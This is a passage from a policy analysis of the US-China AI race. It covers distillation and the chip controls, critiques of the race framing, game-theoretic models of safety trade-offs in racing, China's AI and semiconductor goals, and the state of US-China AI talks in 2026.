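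People who train models tend to give distillation a smaller role. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems with checkable answers, and that this practice produces the big improvements. Chinese companies could pay experts to write the preparatory material, but distillation is much cheaper. The quantities fit this account, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, whereas the agencies put the distilled material at "billions" across all six companies. But a small amount of excellent data can still matter a great deal late in training.

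The White House memo said distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. So distillation probably saves Chinese companies substantial time and money but doesn't account for most of what their models can do.

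Better evidence may come if American companies manage to block it, since the gap should then widen within a generation or two of Chinese models. But blocking it is difficult. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

The dispute matters to the case for denial because Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" even though Chinese models are not far behind. It attributes the small gap to distillation, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and Chinese talent. That may be correct, but a wide gap would also have counted as a success for the controls. The size of the gap therefore can't confirm the argument unless its supporters can say how much each cause narrowed it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because Chinese developers compete with it for customers.

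### Timelines and Chinese self-reliance

Amodei's forecast of very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 was always uncertain, but events since then have made it more plausible that the leader in AI could use AI to extend its lead. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation. This doesn't show that the leader could stop others from using AI in the same way a few months later.

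Supporters can reply that even a modest chance of short timelines justifies the controls, given what China might do with a decisive advantage. But the same reasoning applies to unlikely disasters that the controls could make more likely, such as a conflict over Taiwan and its chip factories.

The most common objection is that denying China chips pushes it to make its own. Anthropic answers that China's chip drive began before the controls and still lags badly. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The executive dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

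This is a good reply to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but the controls may still have helped China pursue it. Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them freely, and the controls gave them a reason to buy from Huawei. Huawei's falling share of computing power is consistent with this, because its output could be growing while Nvidia's grows faster. Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 don't show whether the controls will leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Someone who expects the decisive systems by 2028 can mostly ignore that question, but it is very important if they arrive ten years later.

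## The case that the race story misleads

Supporters of selling chips abroad and supporters of withholding them from China disagree about how to win, but both assume that the two countries are racing. Critics reject this assumption, often with several accusations at once. In Common Dreams, a progressive news site, one writer argued that America and China are running different races and then that the race is "a convenient lie for Big Tech". Critics are really making three separate claims:

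- The story is false. Either China isn't pursuing the same goal, or AI has no finish line that would let one country win.
- The story is self-serving. The companies and officials who tell it gain money, contracts or lighter regulation.
- Believing the story is dangerous, true or not, because it leads countries to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

None of these claims proves another. A chipmaker may profit from a warning that is correct. Two countries that are racing may be foolish to do so. A false story may do little harm if officials repeat it without acting on it.

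### How the criticism developed

Early critics of the race story worried mainly that it was dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race. Rhetoric alone can make people feel too threatened to debate the technology carefully or to cooperate, and it can start a race. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambitions, but they wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that would encourage collaboration.

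Paul Scharre, a former soldier who works at a national security think tank, made a similar point the next year in *Foreign Affairs*. In the passage that CNAS (2019) reprinted, he wrote that the real danger was that a perceived race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that either country would fall behind.

The charge of self-interest came mostly from critics of the technology industry. *US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, followed the race argument through antitrust, data privacy and industrial policy. It found that industry and national security figures used the argument to resist regulation of big technology companies while government support for AI grew. By 2025 the institute thought the argument had also begun to bring companies subsidies and investment by making them seem too strategically important to fail. The British think tank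 Chatham House (2023) listed the race among four doubtful assumptions in AI policy.

Ó hÉigeartaigh brought all three claims together in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The title is stronger than his position. In the passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He calls it a fiction that the two superpowers are already racing for that advantage, but he thinks the story could become true because each country would respond to the other's preparations.

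*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, May 2026), by two American law professors, goes further and argues that an AI race has no finish line, since a country could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival. It also argues that racing ahead often helps the competitor, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

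Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest chips. These leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down. The concession matters because supporters of denial want to exploit that kind of lead. Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to keep any lead small, but Amodei says AI is already helping to build its successors.

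They also accept that an American lead is "worth having", but they object to treating it as so valuable that governments should skip the weighing of costs and benefits they apply to drugs, cars and power plants. Dan Wang, a writer on China quoted by the Lowy Institute, likewise doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, but he still thinks both countries need to "win the AI future".

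### Abiri's argument against deregulating to win

Gilad Abiri teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he accepts the aim of national security and asks whether deregulation would serve it, without trying to show that the race is imaginary. He calls the deregulation policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight now in the hope of setting the rules later from a position of strength.

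Abiri thinks the sacrifice makes sense only on three assumptions, and he rejects them all:

1. *Extra speed produces a lasting lead.* Abiri cites figures from Stanford's *AI Index*, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that deregulates would lose its safeguards for good in return for an advantage that lasts a few months.
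2. *Regulation slows companies down a lot.* Abiri replies that clear rules help companies plan, while uncertainty about who is liable can paralyse them. Environmental standards, he says, didn't kill the car industry but created Tesla and BYD.
3. *The extra speed makes the country safer on balance.* Abiri expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term. Later it would help more people to make biological weapons, and in the end governments would rush to deploy AGI they couldn't control.

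If rival governments reason the same way, each one's deregulation becomes the other's excuse, and all of them end up less safe.

The point about short leads is the strongest, although the 9 and 2 percent are differences in scores, which are a poor measure of time. Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead supports it better. The comparison with cars is less convincing. Environmental standards changed what carmakers built, but that doesn't show that safety rules would speed up AI. Still, Abiri's argument only requires the burden of the rules to be small, and nobody has shown that it is large.

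Abiri's point about short leads also weakens his argument about security. If Chinese companies can match a dangerous American model within months and let anyone download theirs, American rules alone would only delay a terrorist by those months. The rules would still help against accidents and attacks involving American models, but for the worst dangers, his argument seems to need similar rules in China. His argument also works best against people who want almost no oversight, but many supporters of lighter regulation would keep tests for biological and cyber risks.

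### Who has used the argument, and for what

Mark Zuckerberg warned about China in 2018 while senators were questioning him over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. His prepared notes for the hearing, which Abiri quotes, called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. The notes are good evidence of how the company meant to use the China argument, because a breakup of Facebook had very little to do with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg still recommending "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in August 2026.

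According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

In March 2025 companies sent the White House their proposals for the *AI Action Plan*. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's account, invoked it in support of every proposal. These are some of the requests:

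| Company | What it asked for | How it invoked the competition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A voluntary federal partnership in place of a "patchwork" of state rules; faster data center construction; more government use of AI; fewer copyright limits on training data | China's ruling party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" |
| Google | Federal law overriding state laws on the most advanced models | A "global AI competition" that policy will decide |
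| Anthropic | Fewer barriers to deploying AI; more energy; government capacity to test powerful models | Authoritarian governments are "actively courting" American AI companies |

OpenAI would have wanted looser copyright rules and faster construction even if China had no AI companies. This fits the pattern of people using the race framing to justify choices they have made for other reasons. Anthropic's request for government testing shows that a company can also use the framing to ask for more oversight.

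Companies have also taken the argument to voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements urging America to protect its "competitive edge". Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had earlier paid for a website that made much the same argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

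In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Marc Andreessen, who now sits on the president's science council, gave it $12.5 million that year, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). Meta set up two super PACs of its own.

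All this shows that companies find the argument useful, but not that it persuaded lawmakers. The race story also doesn't help every company. Nvidia and Oracle want to sell chips and data center services abroad, and the AI Now Institute points out that export controls, which officials defend with the same story, have closed off a large market to such firms.

Some of the critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses partly on global catastrophic risks and gets its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A resident journalist at the Tarbell Center, which the foundation also funds, wrote Transformer's article. But the foundation has supported the other side too. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded CSET, where several officials behind President Biden's chip controls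 had worked. Transformer disclosed these connections in the article. Andrea Miotti, who worked on the paper by Amadori and colleagues, runs ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence.

### A model of racing

The claim that racing is dangerous has the most formal support. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has these parts:

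- *Capability* (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ.
- *Safety* (s) runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, complete safety. Each team chooses its own level.
- *Enmity* (e) is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

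Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/2e. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone.

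If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity makes both teams choose complete safety. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
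| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in each column. More teams usually make it more dangerous, as does, surprisingly, information about where the teams stand, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry.

A high μ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions. Abiri claims that good rules slow companies down only a little, which amounts to saying that μ is high. If he is right, American companies have little to lose by accepting rules, but racing is also less dangerous than many critics fear.

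### What a mistaken belief does

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is correct and that all teams feel the same enmity, though they note that a more refined model could relax both assumptions. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. If the leader were more careful than that, the team behind would gain by cutting its precautions to overtake. The rival's enmity therefore limits how careful the leader can be, and the leader may misjudge that enmity.

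Suppose that America leads by 0.3 and wants to win. The payoffs in the model then imply these results:

| Rival's enmity as America sees it | Rival's real enmity | America's safety level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | America wins, with a 70% risk of disaster |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | America wins, with a 70% risk of disaster |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | America wins, with no risk |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | The rival wins, with a risk of about 30% |

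If America wrongly thinks its rival is desperate to win, it accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster when it could have had none. Overestimating the rival's capability also raises the risk. If the rival really is desperate and America believes its lead is 0.1 when it is 0.3, America lowers its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. American politicians made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor although the United States was ahead.

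### What later models change

Armstrong's teams choose once, and the winner takes everything. Later researchers have changed these assumptions, with quite different results.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which companies can pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledges make losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 70 percent. It falls to 46 percent if every company pledges half its winnings and regards the donations as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous, but they have to believe that the winner will pay.

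*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) presents a much gloomier model, in which the players race however large the possible catastrophe is. A disaster would hit both countries whichever one caused it, so a country that expects its rival to go ahead gains no protection by waiting. An article for the Lowy Institute describes Washington and Beijing as already in this "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but fears the other getting it first even more. That description is accurate only if each government expects the other to go ahead.

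*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, so its beliefs about its rival matter. The paper bases its argument on the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then racing for it invites war and loss of control, and states that want to survive should prefer not to race.

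*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose, at every moment, a speed between a complete pause and a sprint. The danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both companies may race forever. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

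This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a race story can be self-fulfilling. Where both outcomes are possible, a widely believed story about the rival could lead two cautious players to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the story would make no difference because they would race anyway. Nobody has measured which game the real governments are playing.

Armstrong's model also leaves out two dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that faster development gives safety researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability, so they know less when the next level arrives, even if no company deliberately cuts corners. With Rendall, the same two researchers add the risk of war. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides may overestimate their chances in a war, and a government that feared a rival's sudden breakthrough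 might attack first. Rendall and colleagues admit that this is hard to imagine between two nuclear powers, at least while superintelligence remains theoretical.

### Replies to the critics

A self-interested argument can still be true. Huang profits from selling chips to China, and Amodei profits from keeping chips away from his Chinese competitors, so their interests can't settle which of them is right. An interest is a reason to check a claim against independent evidence. An official who looked into Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project was not convinced. But companies that warned about close Chinese competition were largely right, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

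Some advocates also have no obvious financial interest. Biden administration officials restricted chip sales over the objections of American companies. As they left office in January 2025, they told Axios reporters on background that nearly every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI, according to Transformer. Officials may not say the same things to reporters as they do in private, and they can gain power or reputation from a threat. But the Biden controls are hard to explain as a favor to the chip industry.

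The most serious reply is that ignoring a real rival is dangerous too. In the model, if America mistakes a desperate rival for a relaxed one, it loses the race, but the risk of disaster is about 30 percent, compared with 70 percent if it had raced. Under the model's payoffs, America does better by racing only if it considers losing more than about 57 percent as bad as a disaster. People who think defeat means permanent rule by an authoritarian superpower might well consider it that bad, but most others probably would not if a disaster means human extinction.

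Scholars also disagree about whether the race is the main problem. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) shows its contributors divided over whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Few of the critics want America to ignore China. Rendall and colleagues, for example, recommend that it improve AI safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China doesn't yet seem determined to run.

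## What China is pursuing, and whether the two governments can agree

Advice to avoid provoking a race with China makes sense only if China isn't already racing. China is plainly competing for markets, industrial strength and military power. The evidence that its government is trying to reach AGI first is much weaker.

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on China in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they see AI as a general-purpose technology and want to use it in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices.

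China's main AI plan since 2025 is the AI Plus Initiative (AI+), which the State Council issued that August. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet both targets without building the world's best model. The five-year plan of March 2026 gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, especially in semiconductors.

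These aims are closer to the White House's worry about slow adoption than to the USCC's proposal for a crash programme to reach AGI. But official plans are imperfect evidence of intentions. They are used to direct the work of ministries and provinces, and a government with a secret AGI project would be unlikely to disclose it in them.

Chan also attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so those priorities could change if the shortage eased. Supporters of export controls can therefore argue that the controls keep China out of a race to AGI, but China's published plans are also consistent with critics' view that China never entered one.

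### What the companies say and where the money goes

Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was his company's destination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. But Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

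The spending figures support Lin's caution. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. These figures are better evidence of what Chinese companies can afford than of what they want, since the companies can't freely buy the best chips at any price.

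The Chinese state funds a broad range of technologies. Embodied AI is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund, which is meant to last 20 years and so averages about $7 billion a year. China aims to exploit its strength in electric vehicles, batteries and sensors, which use many of the same parts as robots. The robot maker Unitree says it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

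Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. American companies still earn far more from their models, but China is a serious competitor for users.

The government's most determined effort is in chips. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build a supply chain that doesn't depend on the United States, almost the same phrase that the USCC used for its AGI proposal. Some of the results so far:

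- Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Before 2023 Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of that market.
- Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and another company, Cambricon, plans 500,000.
- A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells, though commercial use is probably years away.

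Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies were trying to build up their own industry and so had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

All this is good evidence that China wants independence, but weak evidence that it is pursuing AGI. China set out to lead the world in semiconductors in 2014, years before anyone had built a large language model, and it needs chips for phones, cars and weapons too. If it had plenty of its own chips, it could still use them to pursue AGI later.

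China's military ambitions are easier to establish. The People's Liberation Army has planned for years for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare. CSET used published contracts to estimate in 2021 that the army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that figure is old and leaves out secret contracts. The military race is therefore real on both sides, though most of the known work is on drones, surveillance and processing intelligence, which don't require AI that surpasses people at everything.

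### How far behind China is

American estimates of China's lag mostly fall between six and nine months:

| Source | Lag | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | The American lead in general |
| Amodei, 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | The leading models |
| Commerce Department, May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023 | Scores on an index of many tests |

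The Commerce Department's figure comes from Axios. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one scale and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American score. Sacks and Amodei gave their own judgments, which may rest partly on figures like Epoch's, so the four estimates may not be fully independent.

A lag in months starts when an American company releases a model, so it excludes anything the company keeps to itself. Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests, which makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is in ordinary work. If AI advances twice as fast, an eight-month lag represents about twice as large a difference in ability.

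The gap in compute looks much wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per unit of electricity.

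If training costs fall as fast as Amodei guessed, a developer with one-fourteenth of the compute should be about 23 months behind. The capability estimates put China less than half that far behind, probably for several reasons.

The comparison covers only two buildings, and a company can also train a model in a smaller data center, spread the work over several, or rent chips abroad. The owner of a giant site may also use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers have also become very good at saving compute. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek and Moonshot have found ways for a model to keep track of long documents with less compute, and several companies store a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on less hardware. American companies use these methods too, but Chan says they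 matter more to Chinese developers, who have little choice. Distillation also saves the Chinese companies work.

Developers trained today's models on chips installed months or years ago, so those models don't yet reflect new sites such as Colossus 2. If compute limits China as much as supporters of denial think, China's lag should grow as American companies release models trained at the newest sites.

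### The record of talks in 2026

The two governments had reached a few agreements on AI before President Trump returned to office. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, their officials met in Geneva in 2024, and later that year the governments agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reviews this history.

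Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that week that the two countries could arrange a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was ahead. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

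The first round of AI talks took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This put AI on the same agenda as tariffs, with economic officials in charge. A few days later Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. They didn't specify what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

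The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

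Trump seemed to reject cooperation almost immediately after agreeing to it. On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the dialogue, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him comparing warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. Soon afterwards he said governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. At the start of October he again turned down calls to work with China on safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

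These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. Trump refused joint rules, which would limit what each country's companies build. A channel for incidents lets the two governments warn each other without imposing such limits.

His officials kept preparing for the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) discusses the speech. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

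Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In the Chinese state account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure it "always remains under human control". Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

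The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. The first wording would cover many uses of AI that the second might not, including drones that choose their own targets. The Chinese account mentions human control only in general terms and includes no agreement on a military rule. Bessent described no way to check compliance.

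Neither government appears to have announced whether the round of talks due in November took place. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Efforts to include other countries

Smaller groups of countries have gone ahead without the two leaders in AI. On 9 November six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

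On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He is unlikely to get American support. Four days earlier, Trump had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

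China presents itself as the more willing partner. In July Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, where China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships could promote Chinese technology as well as safety, much as the American exports programme is supposed to spread American technology. China supports international rules in principle, but it didn't sign the Paris Call, even though the commitments in it were weak.

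### Where the two countries' policies overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues studied whether the two countries worry about the same things. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, including laws, standards, government plans and company papers on AI safety. Most dated from 2023 or later. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line in the original and labeled each relevant passage by the risk it described or the governance method it proposed. For each subject, two of the researchers then rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak and settled disagreements by discussion.

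They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. Both countries, for example, want AI systems to be reliable and want users to know more about how those systems work. The American standards agency, NIST, treats this transparency as a basis for accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models. The two countries also agree that companies, researchers and others should help make the rules.

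The study has several weaknesses. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese. The researchers checked the consistency of their labels through discussion rather than with a statistical test. Many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Trump's administration also tends to avoid the word "safety". Countries can also use the same words for different things, so a rule on transparency may help users in one country and censors in the other.

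Even so, the study is good evidence that the two governments have something to discuss. The researchers left out international declarations, which governments often write to please foreigners, so the overlap comes from what each country tells its own people and companies. But agreeing that AI should be reliable is very different from agreeing to limit it, and the study didn't test whether either country would accept inspections.

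### Does the race framing prevent an agreement?

Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race does a good deal of harm. Xiao thinks the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust, which such talk makes worse because any politician who cooperates appears to be giving up an advantage. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when a government might mistake another country's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack and have very little time to check.

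Xiao proposes starting with small steps, such as comparing methods of safety testing, rehearsing accidents together and setting up a way to communicate about incidents. The American and Chinese governments adopted much of this programme in 2026 while American officials kept talking about winning, so the race framing didn't prevent the first steps. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise cooperated on nuclear safety during an open arms race, as Siddiqui and colleagues note.

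Trump's refusal to go further is the best evidence for Xiao's view, since Trump gave America's lead as his reason. But he also opposes rules that have nothing to do with China. He rejected calls to slow AI development at home and opposed global regulation in general. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He would probably have refused joint rules even if China had been ten years behind. In his case the race framing looks mostly like a justification, though it may have made the refusal easier to defend.

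The race framing may have had more influence on Congress. When Trump went to Beijing in May, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, argued against giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to officials about the difficulty of "winning the AI race" while managing security risks. Pressure from both parties makes concessions politically difficult, particularly on chips. But both senators were also responding to specific fears about Chinese power, which they might have had without the word "race".

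The disputes could obstruct an agreement by themselves. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Bessent accuses China of producing "dangerous" models that attackers use against computer systems. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to an alleged Chinese spy, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two countries also disagree about Taiwan, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name the chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as the main threats to better relations.

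PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two governments that each see the other as the problem. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators think Washington asked for talks because it was losing its lead, and they expect more US controls whatever China does.

A treaty limiting advanced AI would also be hard to verify, however the contest is described. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but such images don't show what a data center's chips are computing. Each country would have to let the other examine some of its most valuable technology, and the country that was behind could learn a lot from the inspection. Neither China nor the United States appears to have offered such access.

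These obstacles explain the absence of binding limits better than the race framing does. They don't explain why the incident channel is still so vague, because neither country would lose any of its lead by settling the details. If the two presidents leave Miami without deciding what counts as an incident and who answers the call, the reason will more likely be distrust or neglect than a determination to win.

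## What surveys and text studies show about the framing's effect

The senators who oppose selling advanced chips to China might oppose it without ever using the word "race", so their speeches can't show whether the framing influenced them. Researchers have looked for its influence with three kinds of evidence, which differ a great deal in what they can prove:

- Word counts show who uses the framing and how often. OpenAI's 30-odd mentions of China in its proposals for the *AI Action Plan* are evidence of this kind.
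- Surveys show how many people agree with it, but not what persuaded them.
- Randomized experiments can show an effect, because chance alone decides who reads the framing. If the groups then answer differently, the framing is the likely cause.

Even a good experiment shows an effect only on the people who took part and on whatever the researchers measured.

### How far the public agrees

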